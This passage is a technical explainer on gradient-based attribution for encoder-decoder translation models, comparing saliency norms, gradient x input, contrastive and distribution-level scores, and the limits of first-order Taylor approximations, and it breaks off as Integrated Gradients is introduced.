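# Gradient-based input attribution in encoder-decoder models and the limits of linear approximation

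## Encoder-decoder models, their two inputs and the idea of gradient saliency

An encoder-decoder model is a neural network that turns one sequence into another. Its encoder reads an input sequence, the source, and its decoder produces the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In translation, for example, the source might be a German sentence and the output an English one. Input attribution gives each input token a score for its influence on a particular prediction. A common method computes these scores from gradients, which measure how fast the prediction changes when the input changes slightly. In an encoder-decoder model, the decoder also takes in the tokens it has already produced, so every prediction has two inputs, and scores for the source alone omit one of them.

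Most large language models no longer use the encoder-decoder design. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) complain that the field moved to decoder-only models, which run prompt and output through a single stack of layers, without rigorously comparing the two designs. In their own tests, on models of roughly 150 million to 8 billion parameters, the decoder-only design made better use of pretraining compute overall. After instruction tuning, the encoder-decoder design did as well or better on various tasks, and it generated text more efficiently.

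The encoder-decoder design is still current in translation and speech recognition. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) at Meta built translation systems of both kinds; the encoder-decoder one accepts about 1,600 languages and translates into 250. Speech recognisers take audio as their source. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ranks 86 of them. In the March 2026 figures, Cohere Labs Transcribe, which joins an audio encoder to a Transformer decoder, has the lowest average word error rate on short English recordings, at 5.42 per cent.

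### One prediction, step by step

Write x for the source sequence and y for the output sequence, with y₁ its first token, y₂ its second, and so on. The model assigns a probability to a whole output by multiplying one factor per token:

P(y | x) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

The tokens y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the target prefix. The product follows exactly from the chain rule of probability, so an analyst can examine each factor separately and ask which inputs mattered to it.

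*Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) works through a German example: "Herr Kommissar, liebe Kolleginnen und Kollegen! Zunächst herzlichen Dank, Herr Burtone, für Ihren Bericht." The human translation opens "Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen, I should like to begin by thanking Mr Burtone". Suppose the decoder already has "Commissioner, ladies and". The model is a Transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, and it produces the next token, "gentlemen", as follows.

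The model first converts both sequences into vectors. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, dividing the rare name "Burtone" into three, and a learned table gives each token an embedding, which is a vector of 512 numbers in the standard model of Vaswani and colleagues. The network adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, since nothing else in the design represents word order.

The German vectors then pass through this model's six encoder layers. Each layer applies self-attention, in which every position takes a weighted average of vectors computed from all positions, and then a small feed-forward network. After the last layer, the vector at "Kollegen" also contains information from the rest of the sentence.

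The decoder processes the English target prefix in much the same way, except that a mask blocks each position from using later ones. The vector at "and", the last token so far, can include information from "Commissioner" and "ladies", and the model uses it to predict the next token.

Source and prefix meet in cross-attention. The decoder's vector at "and" yields a query q, and each encoder output j yields a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. With d the number of entries in a key, the layer computes

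αⱼ = softmaxⱼ(q · kⱼ / √d), z = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ

The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights αⱼ are positive and add up to one. The output z is thus a weighted average of source information. The layer adds z to the existing vector, so it also passes on what the decoder has gathered from the prefix. The model of Ferrando and Costa-jussà has six layers with four attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) in each, so it computes 24 such sets of weights at every step.

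After the last layer, a linear map gives every vocabulary entry a score, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities, such as P("gentlemen" | "Commissioner, ladies and", x).

The model could have predicted that word from either input. "Kolleginnen und Kollegen" supports it, but an English speaker who had never seen the German could complete "ladies and" just as easily. The probability alone does not show which input the model relied on.

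### Forced and free decoding

In free decoding, the model picks a token, appends it to the prefix and repeats until it produces an end marker. The usual procedure, beam search, keeps several partial translations at once, so a token in the output may not have been the most probable one at its step, as Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) point out in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*. In forced decoding, the analyst supplies the output sequence, typically a human reference translation, and the model only assigns probabilities to it. Training usually works the same way, where it is called teacher forcing.

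The choice between forced and free decoding affects what a score explains. In the example, the model's most probable tokens differ from the reference in four places: "Mr" for "Commissioner", "first" for "I", "would" for "should" and "start" for "begin". A forced-decoding score for "Commissioner" therefore explains a token that the model would not have picked. Ding and colleagues accept this drawback because human annotators have marked word correspondences for reference translations but not for the model's own. They warn that forcing an unlikely token may produce noisy scores. Free decoding avoids that problem but leaves them without human annotations to compare against. *Inseq* (2023), a software toolkit by Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, also lets users supply their own output text, with a similar warning about text far from what the model would naturally produce.

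Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, compute attributions for two translation models on both reference translations and the models' own output. They use the attributions for reference translations to test whether the scores help another model reproduce the human translation, and those for the models' own output to test whether the scores help it imitate the original translation model. Only the second test concerns how the original model behaves when it generates a translation on its own.

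### Why attention weights did not settle the matter

At every step, cross-attention already assigns the source tokens positive weights that sum to one. These weights resemble attribution scores, and in 2019 Ding and colleagues described using them that way as common practice in word alignment, the task of matching each output word to its source word.

Their objection is that the attention weights at a given step are the same for every candidate word, because the model computes them before it chooses an output word and derives every candidate's probability from the same final decoder vector. At the step after "ladies and gentlemen," for example, the reference has "I" and the model preferred "first". The word "first" translates "Zunächst", but "I" has no counterpart in the German, which contains no pronoun for the speaker. Any sensible account of influence should therefore distinguish between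 the two candidates, which attention weights cannot do.

Another difficulty is that the weights attach to encoder outputs, which have already mixed information from across the sentence, so a large weight on the position of "Kollegen" is not quite a large weight on the word itself. The analyst also has to decide which of the 24 sets of weights to read, or how to average them.

Attention weights still have some value. Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that they are quite informative about how much a prediction relies on the source as opposed to the prefix. The objection is only that they cannot explain why the model produced one word rather than another.

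### The gradient as sensitivity

A gradient measures how sensitive the probability of a specified output word is to small changes in the input. For example, a small change to one of the 512 numbers in the embedding of "ladies" changes P("gentlemen"). The derivative is the ratio of the change in probability to the change in that number, as the change in the number shrinks towards zero. If the derivative is 0.2, raising the number by 0.01 raises the probability by about 0.002. The 512 derivatives together form a vector, the gradient of the prediction with respect to that token's embedding. A long gradient vector means that small changes to the embedding can change the probability a lot. Researchers disagree on how best to reduce the vector to one score per token.

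The gradients for "I" and "first" at the same step will generally differ, since each word's probability depends on the final decoder vector through its own set of output weights. The probabilities of all words in the vocabulary sum to one whatever the input, so their gradients sum to zero, and a small change to the input that raises one word's probability must lower the combined probability of the others.

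The calculation takes little compute for a single prediction. Back-propagation, the algorithm that also trains the network, starts from one number at the output and applies the chain rule backwards through the layers. It reaches the source embeddings through cross-attention and the encoder, and the prefix embeddings through the decoder's self-attention. One backward pass therefore yields the gradients for all source and prefix tokens, which give a full row of scores. Each output token has its own output number and prefix, so a translation of 20 tokens needs 20 passes.

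In the example, "Herr" occurs twice, and both occurrences use the same row of the embedding table. A gradient with respect to the table would merge them, so Ding and colleagues make a separate copy of the embedding for each occurrence.

Together, the rows form a matrix. Sarti and colleagues show one for M2M-100, a multilingual encoder-decoder model, translating "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch. The scores below combine gradients with embeddings. Each row corresponds to one output token, and the last four columns give the scores for the target prefix.

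| Output token | The | teacher | loses | her | job | De | leraar | verliest | zijn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | | | | |
| leraar | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | | | |
| verliest | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | | |
| zijn | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 | |
| baan | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

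The triangle on the right is empty because no token can depend on a later one. The row for "zijn" shows a translation error: "zijn" means "his", where the English has "her". The source word "teacher" gets a score of only 0.03, while "leraar" (a male teacher), which the model generated earlier, gets 0.13. Without the prefix columns, a reader would see that the pronoun depends mainly on "her" and have no clue to where the masculine form came from. Sarti and colleagues offer the example as a way of forming hypotheses about the error, which seems right because a score of 0.13 does not show that "leraar" caused it.

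### From images to output prefixes

Gradient saliency came to language processing from image recognition. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranked the pixels of an image by their influence on the score for a class such as "dog". If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would give the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The pixels with the largest derivatives are those where the smallest change affects the score most. The method takes one backward pass per class. For colour images, it uses the largest derivative magnitude across each pixel's three channels.

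The maps were tested by using them to locate objects, with a network trained on labels that named the object in each picture but not its position. The top-five localisation error in a 2013 competition was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which was trained with position labels. Large gradients therefore tend to fall on the object, though a colour-segmentation step contributed to this result, and locating the object is not the same as explaining the score.

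Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the idea to text, using word embeddings in place of pixels. One of their models was an encoder-decoder trained to reproduce its own input on 4 million English sentences, averaging 22.5 words. It used LSTMs, an older recurrent design that reads a sentence word by word, and the decoder worked from a compressed vector representation of the source. At each decoding step, Li and colleagues back-propagated to every preceding word, in both the source and the output so far, and plotted the average size of the derivatives as a heatmap.

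When the model was about to output "hate", the most influential part of the source was the region around "hate". The same held for "movie", "plot" and "boring", so the model had in effect learned an alignment without being explicitly trained to do so. As decoding went on, the source's influence faded and the earlier output words gained influence, which Li and colleagues described as the language model gradually taking over. When the model was about to output "boring", the output words "plot" and "is" had more influence than the word "boring" in the source.

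This fading is striking in a copying task, because the right answer is always in the source. But it is weak evidence about modern systems. Li and colleagues identified the pattern by looking at heatmaps, and the fading may be partly due to their decoder, which had no cross-attention and so could not return to individual source positions at each step.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that gradients can miss an influential part of the input. A simple recurrent network classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but the gradients gave almost no weight to "I hate the movie". The network classified the second clause on its own as confidently positive, so it must have used the first clause to classify the full sentence as negative. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives are perhaps only a rough approximation and might not work for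 highly non-linear cases.

The first heatmaps covered both the source and the prefix. When Ding and colleagues applied gradients to translation four years later, they scored only source words because they wanted word alignments. Ferrando and Costa-jussà called that analysis potentially incomplete and returned to taking gradients for both inputs.

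## From a gradient to one score per token

Back-propagation gives every source and prefix token a vector of derivatives, but a table like the Dutch one above needs a single number per token. That number depends on how the analyst reduces the vector and on whether the analyst differentiated the output word's probability, the logarithm of that probability, or the raw score that enters the final softmax. Either choice can change which token ranks highest.

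### Norms and products

Write e for a token's embedding, g for the gradient with respect to it, and d for the number of entries in each. Li and colleagues, in their early heatmaps, took the mean absolute value:

(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) / d

Without the division by d, this is the L1 norm, which Yin and Neubig (2022) use in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. Since d is the same for every token, dividing by it doesn't change how the tokens rank. The L2 norm, √(g₁² + … + g_d²), is the ordinary length of the vector. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove that it measures the largest change in the output that can result from shifting the embedding a small, fixed distance in any direction. The L1 norm measures the largest change when each entry of the embedding can move independently by a small, fixed amount. The L1 and L2 norms can rank tokens differently.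 For example, the gradient (1, 0) has a larger L2 norm than (0.6, 0.6), at 1 against 0.85, but a smaller L1 norm, at 1 against 1.2.

Norms are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a token that supports the predicted word from one that counts against it. Gradient × input can, because it takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

g · e = g₁e₁ + … + g_d e_d

A made-up example with two-number embeddings shows how far the scores can diverge.

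| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient | (0.3, 0.5) | (−0.2, −0.1) |
| Mean absolute value | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| L2 norm | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Gradient × input | 0.1 | −0.3 |

A scores more than twice as high as B by either norm, but B scores three times as high as A by the size of the product. The ranking reverses because the product also depends on the angle between gradient and embedding. A's gradient is long but almost perpendicular to its embedding, so the two terms of the product, 0.6 and −0.5, nearly cancel. The gradient for B is short but points in almost the opposite direction to its embedding.

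The result also depends on how the analyst treats the sign. Ding and colleagues align each output word to the source word with the highest signed score, which here is A. For their visualisations, they set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest, so A would get all the weight and B none. They mention the softmax as an alternative, which would give B 40 per cent of the weight.

"Gradient × input" also refers to more than one formula. In their case study of gender bias, Sarti and colleagues multiply gradient and embedding entry by entry, then take the L2 norm of the result instead of summing it. This discards the sign, which is consistent with their Dutch table having no negative numbers. It also prevents the cancellation, so A would score 0.78 and B 0.22, the same ranking as the plain norms give.

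A related problem arises when the tokeniser splits a word, such as "Burtone". Inseq, the toolkit of Sarti and colleagues, can merge the pieces' vectors before reducing them to a single score. The order of these steps does not affect sums or dot products, but it does affect norms, because the norm of a sum is generally smaller than the sum of the norms.

### Gradient × input as a derivative

Ding and colleagues regard the mean absolute value as insufficiently principled and derive gradient × input from a closer analogy with images. For each position in the source, imagine a vector o with one entry per vocabulary word, equal to 1 for the word that occurs there and 0 for all others. This is called a one-hot vector. If Wₖ is the row of the embedding table for word k, the embedding at that position is

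e = Σₖ oₖWₖ

In practice, the model simply looks up the row, but the result is the same. By the chain rule, the derivative of the predicted word's probability p with respect to entry k is

∂p/∂oₖ = g · Wₖ

For the word that actually occurs, Wₖ is e, and the derivative is g · e.

The entries of o are analogous to pixels. However, a black pixel is still part of the picture even though its value is 0, while a 0 in o only means that the corresponding word is absent. Ding and colleagues therefore keep only the derivative for the word that occurs.

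The score is exactly the rate at which the probability changes as the token's embedding is scaled. Raising A's entry from 1 to 1.01 would stretch its embedding from (2, −1) to (2.02, −1.01) and raise the probability by about 0.001. Treating the score as the effect of the word's presence means extrapolating from a 1 per cent stretch to the word's removal, which relies on a linear approximation.

This derivation does not clearly make the product more principled than a norm. Both come from exact derivatives, the product with respect to the one-hot entry and the norm with respect to the embedding. The analogy with images is weakest where the derivation relies on it, because a pixel can be slightly brighter but a sentence cannot contain 1.01 of a word. The product also depends on what counts as the embedding. A Transformer adds a position vector to the word's embedding, which leaves the gradient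 unchanged, but multiplying by the sum would change the product. Ding and colleagues multiply by the word's embedding alone.

The chain rule also explains why Ding and colleagues make a separate copy of the embedding for each occurrence of a repeated word such as "Herr". Without the copies, two occurrences share one embedding row, and the gradient with respect to that row is g₁ + g₂, the sum of the gradients at the two positions. If g₁ were (0.3, 0.5) and g₂ were (−0.2, −0.1), the analyst would see only (0.1, 0.4) and could not recover either gradient from it.

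### Logit, log-probability or probability

The raw score that the model gives each vocabulary word before the softmax is called a logit. With zₖ the logit of word k, the probability of a word w satisfies

log p_w = z_w − log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The second term, the normaliser, makes the probabilities sum to one. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to a token's embedding. Differentiating gives

∇log p_w = ∇z_w − Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ

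∇p_w = p_w ∇log p_w

The second equation shows that the gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by the positive factor p_w, which is the same for every input token. The two therefore rank tokens identically at a single input, whichever reduction the analyst uses. The logit can give a different ranking because its gradient leaves out the normaliser. A token can get a high logit score even if changing it raises every logit by the same amount and so leaves all probabilities unchanged.

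Probabilities have a different weakness, which appears when the model is confident. Because the pₖ sum to one, the first equation can also take the form

∇log p_w = Σₖ pₖ(∇z_w − ∇zₖ)

The term for k = w is zero, and the remaining weights add up to 1 − p_w. As p_w approaches 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero, and so does the gradient of the probability. With a vocabulary of two words, the gradient of the log-probability is half the gradient of the logit difference when p_w is 0.5, but a hundredth of it when p_w is 0.99. Small scores may then reflect the model's certainty and carry little information about the input. Shrinkage shared by all tokens does not change their ranking within one prediction, but it makes scores hard to compare between predictions.

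The probability's gradient also shrinks as p_w approaches 0, but the log-probability's gradient need not. Ding and colleagues differentiate the probability, so their scores tend to be small when forced decoding imposes an unlikely word.

Probability and log-probability no longer agree once a method averages gradients over several inputs, because the factor p_w varies between inputs. Suppose that at one input the model gives the word a probability of 0.9, and the log-probability scores of two tokens are 0.1 and 0.3. At another input, the probability is 0.1 and the scores are 0.8 and 0.2. The average scores are 0.45 and 0.25, so the first token ranks higher. Multiplying the scores by the probabilities before averaging gives 0.085 and 0.145, so the second token ranks higher.

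Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured the size of such differences using Integrated Gradients. This method averages gradients along the straight line from a baseline to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Nguyen used all-zero embeddings as the baseline. The model was OLMoE-1B-7B, a decoder-only model that routes each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. It answered 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen ranked the prompt tokens by each score and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, and by the overlap between their top five tokens.

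| Outputs compared | Spearman correlation | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The disagreement in the last row must come from the averaging, because those two outputs would agree perfectly at any single point on the line. The model may give the answer word little probability near the all-zero baseline, in which case the probability version gives that part of the line little weight, while the log-probability version gives it full weight. When Nguyen kept the logit but stopped the model's own earlier output from receiving any attribution, the new ranking of the prompt tokens correlated at 0.63 with the old one. Changing the output score thus reordered the prompt tokens about as much as excluding the model's earlier output did.

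These figures may not carry over to a translation model. Integrated Gradients scores should add up to the change in output between the baseline and the actual input, but on the model tested they were far off. In a related test on 60 questions, the median discrepancy was 56 per cent of the change with 20 points on the line, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200. Nguyen traced most of the discrepancy to the routing, which switches abruptly between experts as the input moves along the line. A model without routing might show smaller differences between scores. The rankings still carried some information, since deleting tokens in order of their logit scores beat random deletion for 91 per cent of the output tokens tested.

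### Contrasts between two words

At the step where the translation model preferred "first" and the reference has "I", an analyst may want to know why the model favoured one over the other. Yin and Neubig answer such questions by differentiating the difference between the model's outputs for the predicted word w and an alternative f, which they call the foil. With log-probabilities, the normaliser cancels:

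log p_w − log p_f = z_w − z_f

The contrast therefore gives the same result with logits as with log-probabilities. A change that raises all logits equally no longer affects the score, and the gradient does not have to vanish when the model is confident. For gradient × input, the contrastive score is the token's score for w minus its score for f. For a norm, the analyst must subtract the gradients before taking the norm, since two gradients of equal length can point in opposite directions.

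Yin and Neubig argue that contrasts are useful because a language model determines many things at once when it picks a word, including its part of speech, number, tense and meaning, and an ordinary score combines the evidence for all of them. The rewritten gradient of log p_w above shows this, since it is an average of the contrasts with every other word, weighted by their probabilities. In Yin and Neubig's example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input usually gives most credit to the last token before the prediction, here "from", which explains little beyond the "-ing". The token that stands out is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

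To apply the method to an encoder-decoder model, the analyst takes the gradient of the same difference with respect to both the source and the prefix embeddings. Yin and Neubig tried this on a MarianMT model that translates English into Romance languages. For the English sentence "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today", the model had produced "J'ai commandé un nouveau vase et", and the next word was "il". The ordinary and contrastive scores both highlighted the English "vase", but only the contrast with the feminine "elle" also highlighted "nouveau vase" in the French prefix, where the masculine gender is visible. In another example, the ordinary score for the formal "votre" ("your") highlighted only English words, which do not mark formality, while the contrast with the informal "ton" highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez" in the prefix. These are illustrations from a set of five, so they don't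 establish how often a contrast reveals this kind of information.

In a larger test, Yin and Neubig used pairs of English sentences that differ in one word and in grammaticality, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". They used simple rules to mark the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, here "teenagers". They then measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the marked word always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. Averaged over 12 kinds of sentence pair, contrast raised the score of gradient × input from 0.58 to 0.64 on GPT-2, where random scores got 0.58. On GPT-Neo, a similar model, it raised the score from 0.57 to 0.59, which only matched random scores.

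The averages combine very different results. On GPT-2, contrast raised the result from 0.50 to 0.86 for pairs like the "teenagers" one, but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.51 for pairs like "this mouse" and "this mice". In the latter, the deciding word comes immediately before the prediction, where the ordinary score tends to point anyway. Contrast was also consistently better only when the model preferred the grammatical word. That limitation may come from the test, since the rules mark the word that should determine the choice, and a model that gets the grammar wrong may have relied on something else.

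Yin and Neubig also asked ten machine-learning graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability. Across 4,000 answers, they were right 61.4 per cent of the time with no explanation, 64.0 per cent with gradient × input and 65.6 per cent with its contrastive version. When the comparison also included a method that erases tokens, the estimated gain from contrast was 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.050). This benefit is small, even though the task favours contrastive explanations, which are meant to explain why a model ranks one word above another.

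A contrast also requires the analyst to choose a foil, and an analyst who tries several can pick the one with the most appealing explanation. The explanation depends on the foil in an at least partly systematic way. When Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 foils by the explanations they produced on GPT-2, grammatically similar words often landed in the same group, such as feminine pronouns when the predicted word was "he".

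Inseq implements the contrast as a difference between probabilities, so the normaliser does not cancel. Its gradient is p_w∇log p_w − p_f∇log p_f. If the foil is very unlikely, the second term is almost zero and the result is close to an ordinary probability score.

### Scoring the whole distribution

Translation often allows several good next words, and a score for any one of them may then be somewhat arbitrary. Liu and colleagues propose scores that do not require a particular word. Let h be the model's final internal vector at the current step, from which it computes the logits, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to one token's embedding. For a chosen direction v, the token's score is the L2 norm of vᵀJ. This equals the gradient norm of the single number v · h with v held fixed, so one backward pass suffices for all tokens. Liu and colleagues offer three choices of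 v:

- Semantic Scope uses the output weights of the word in question. Since v · h is then the word's logit, this is the ordinary gradient norm of a logit.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of h itself and so measures influence on the length of h. A longer h in the same direction multiplies all logits by the same factor and makes the model more confident.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement of h changes the whole probability distribution the most.

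Fisher Scope takes this indirect route because the obvious alternative fails. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is zero when the input has not changed and can never be negative. The actual input is therefore a minimum, and the gradient there is zero for every token. The first informative term is quadratic. With p the vector of probabilities and U the matrix of output weights, its curvature with respect to h is

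F = Uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)U

Fisher Scope takes v to be the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue. This formula uses only quantities available from the model's output, so evaluating it requires no further passes through the network.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with LLaMA-3.2 3B translating Dante. For "mondo", the model puts most of its probability on "world", and Fisher Scope links the prediction to that one source word. For "priegoti ch'a la mente altrui mi rechi", roughly "I pray thee to bring me to another's mind", the model spreads its probability over several phrasings, and Fisher Scope spreads its scores over several source words.

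They also tested the scores on six decoder-only models, with English passages and German–English translations. They replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 or 20 per cent of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, they compared the best Scope with the better of gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. The Scope produced a significantly larger fall in ten. Integrated Gradients produced a larger fall on the translations with Gemma-3 4B, and one comparison was inconclusive. The margins were often small. On the translations with LLaMA-3.2 1B, for example, the average fall was 1.09 for Temperature Scope, 1.04 for gradient × input and 0.30 for random tokens.

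For a given prefix, Fisher and Temperature Scope give the same scores whichever word the analyst asks about, so neither can explain why the model preferred "first" to "I". Ding and colleagues rejected attention weights for this same property. Yet the two Scopes did at least as well as word-specific scores in most settings, even though the test measured the fall for one particular word. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens with the most influence on the whole distribution are also those on which its likely words depend most. If so, a score can do well on the test by finding generally important tokens, and the test is a poor guide to which score best explains a choice between two candidates.

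Semantic Scope and the gradient × input baseline both start from the target word's logit, so the same results allow a comparison of norm and product on the same output. Each caused the larger fall in six of the 12 combinations. On translation, gradient × input caused the larger fall on four of the six models, by 0.06 to 0.11, and the smaller fall on the other two, by no more than 0.02.

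## What a first-order approximation can and cannot establish

Gradient × input is an exact rate of change, but people usually read it as a contribution, the part of a prediction that comes from one token. Ferrando and Costa-jussà give a short argument for gradient scores that points towards this reading. They replace the model with its first-order Taylor approximation, a linear function that matches the model near the actual input, and extend that function to an input of zeros.

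### The Taylor argument, line by line

Let f be the probability of the output word. In this section, x stands for the embeddings that the analyst wants to score, joined end to end into one long vector. For another input x̂ close to x,

f(x̂) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · (x̂ − x)

This is the standard first-order expansion around x. Rearranging it gives

f(x) ≈ f(x̂) + ∇f(x) · (x − x̂)

which assumes nothing new. Ferrando and Costa-jussà then set x̂ to the zero vector and write

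f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · x

The right-hand side is the sum of the gradient × input scores of all the tokens, so this line appears to divide the prediction into one share per token. For a function with continuous second derivatives, the exact version is

f(x) − f(0) = ∇f(x) · x − ½ xᵀHx

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, at some point on the straight line between 0 and x. The approximation therefore leaves out both f(0) and the term containing H, and the argument gives no reason to think that either is small.

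Dropping f(0) cannot be right in general. Adding a constant to f changes f(x) but not the gradient, so the last line of the argument cannot hold both before and after the constant is added. When f is a probability, f(0) is never exactly zero, because the softmax gives every word a positive probability for any input. Cui and Fan (2026) make the same point about images in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, where they note that an object detector still outputs bounding boxes and class scores when its input is completely black.

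In an encoder-decoder model, f(0) depends on which embeddings x contains. If x contains only the source embeddings, f(0) is the probability the decoder gives the word given the prefix and a blank source. For "gentlemen" after "ladies and", this could be nearly as high as f(x), in which case the source scores should add up to almost zero rather than to f(x).

Omitting f(0) is a more serious mistake with log-probabilities. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.9 with the input and 0.001 without it. The log-probabilities are −0.11 and −6.91, so the input raises the log-probability by 6.80, but the argument implies that the scores should add up to −0.11. The analyst can fix this by keeping f(0) and treating the sum of the scores as an estimate of f(x) − f(0).

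The distance from x to zero is the full length of x, but a linear approximation is reliable only near x. How near depends on the curvature, which the gradient does not measure. The zero vector is also an unusual input because it stands for no word in the vocabulary. A Transformer would still add position vectors to it, so the model would receive a sequence of positions with no words in them.

Even if the last line were exact, it would support gradient × input, not the gradient norm. Ferrando and Costa-jussà interpret the entries of the gradient as coefficients that measure the input's impact, then score each prefix token by the norm of its gradient, averaged over noisy copies of the prefix. But a term in a linear function contributes its coefficient times its value, and the norm leaves out the value. The norm can be justified separately as the largest effect of a small shift in any direction,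 which doesn't require f(0) or the zero vector.

Coefficients can mislead even when a model is exactly linear. Suppose one input is a target quantity plus some unrelated noise, and another input is the noise alone. Subtracting the second input from the first recovers the target, so a good model gives the noise input a weight of −1, although that input has no statistical association with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and lists gradients and Integrated Gradients among the methods that assign them importance. The score correctly shows that the model uses the noise input, but it is misleading if read as a sign that the input carries information about the target. Similarly, a large score for a source token can show that the output word depends on it without showing that one translates the other.

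### What remains true for small changes

If δ is a change to the embeddings, the error in

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ

shrinks with the square of the length of δ, so halving a small change cuts the error to about a quarter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, likewise prove that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes to a feature.

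This guarantee is of limited use for text. The embedding table contains a finite number of vectors, so no sentence lies arbitrarily close to another, and the changes that interest a translator are replacements or deletions of whole words. To estimate the effect of replacing "Herr" with "Frau", for example, an analyst could multiply the gradient at "Herr" by the difference between the two embeddings:

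∇f(x) · (e_Frau − e_Herr)

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) write gradient × input in this form for components inside a language model, but use a second real input in place of zeros. The endpoint is then something the model could receive, but the step is not necessarily shorter. Two embeddings of equal length at right angles are about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from zero. Arora and colleagues also warn that gradients can be an unreliable approximation of the effect of changing a component directly.

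### Two toy models

The effect of the missing second-order term is easiest to see in a model with two features, a source feature s and a prefix feature p. Each equals 1 when present and 0 when absent.

In one model, either feature is enough:

f = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − p) = s + p − sp

This is a simplified picture of "gentlemen", which both "Kolleginnen und Kollegen" and "ladies and" support. In the other model, both features are necessary:

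f = sp

The French pronoun "il" in the earlier vase example is roughly like this, since the English shows that a pronoun is needed and the French prefix shows that it should be masculine. In both models, f is 1 when both features are present and 0 when both are absent.

| | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input for s and p | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Fall in f when s alone goes to 0 | 0 | 1 |
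| Fall in f when both go to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross second derivative | −1 | +1 |
| Integrated Gradients for s and p | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

When either feature suffices, the derivative with respect to s is 1 − p, which is 0 because p is present. The derivative with respect to p is likewise 0, so both scores are 0, even though removing both features lowers f from 1 to 0. When both features are needed, the derivatives are p and s, so each score is 1. The scores add up to 2, although f cannot fall by more than 1.

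The cross second derivative, ∂²f/∂s∂p, accounts for the difference. It measures how much the effect of one feature depends on the other. For these two functions, the change in f when both features go from 1 to 0 is exactly

−(sum of the gradient × input scores) + ∂²f/∂s∂p

This gives 0 − 1 = −1 when either input suffices and −2 + 1 = −1 when both are needed. A function with more complicated curvature would need further terms.

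In both models, the linear approximation is accurate for small changes but not for large ones. When both features fall by 0.01, the output of the either-suffices model falls by 0.0001 and that of the both-needed model falls by 0.0199, close to the gradient's predictions of 0 and 0.02. When both features fall by 1, the gradient predicts falls of 0 and 2, but each model's output falls by 1.

In the toy models, gradient × input correctly gives the effect of removing one feature while the other stays in place, because each model is a straight line in each feature taken separately. A Transformer is not a straight line in its embeddings. Even in the toy models, it is a mistake to add up the separate effects or to conclude from two zeros that neither feature mattered. In translation, this mistake is most tempting where the prefix already makes the next word predictable, since low scores for both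 source and prefix may mean that either one alone is enough to predict the word.

The number of possible interactions grows rapidly with the number of tokens. Arora and colleagues point out that a complete causal account of n components requires testing every subset, which takes 2ⁿ runs of the model. For 20 tokens, that is more than a million runs to explain one prediction.

### Integrated Gradients

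Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) as a way to avoid relying on the gradient at a single point. With x′ as the baseline, the score for entry i of the input is

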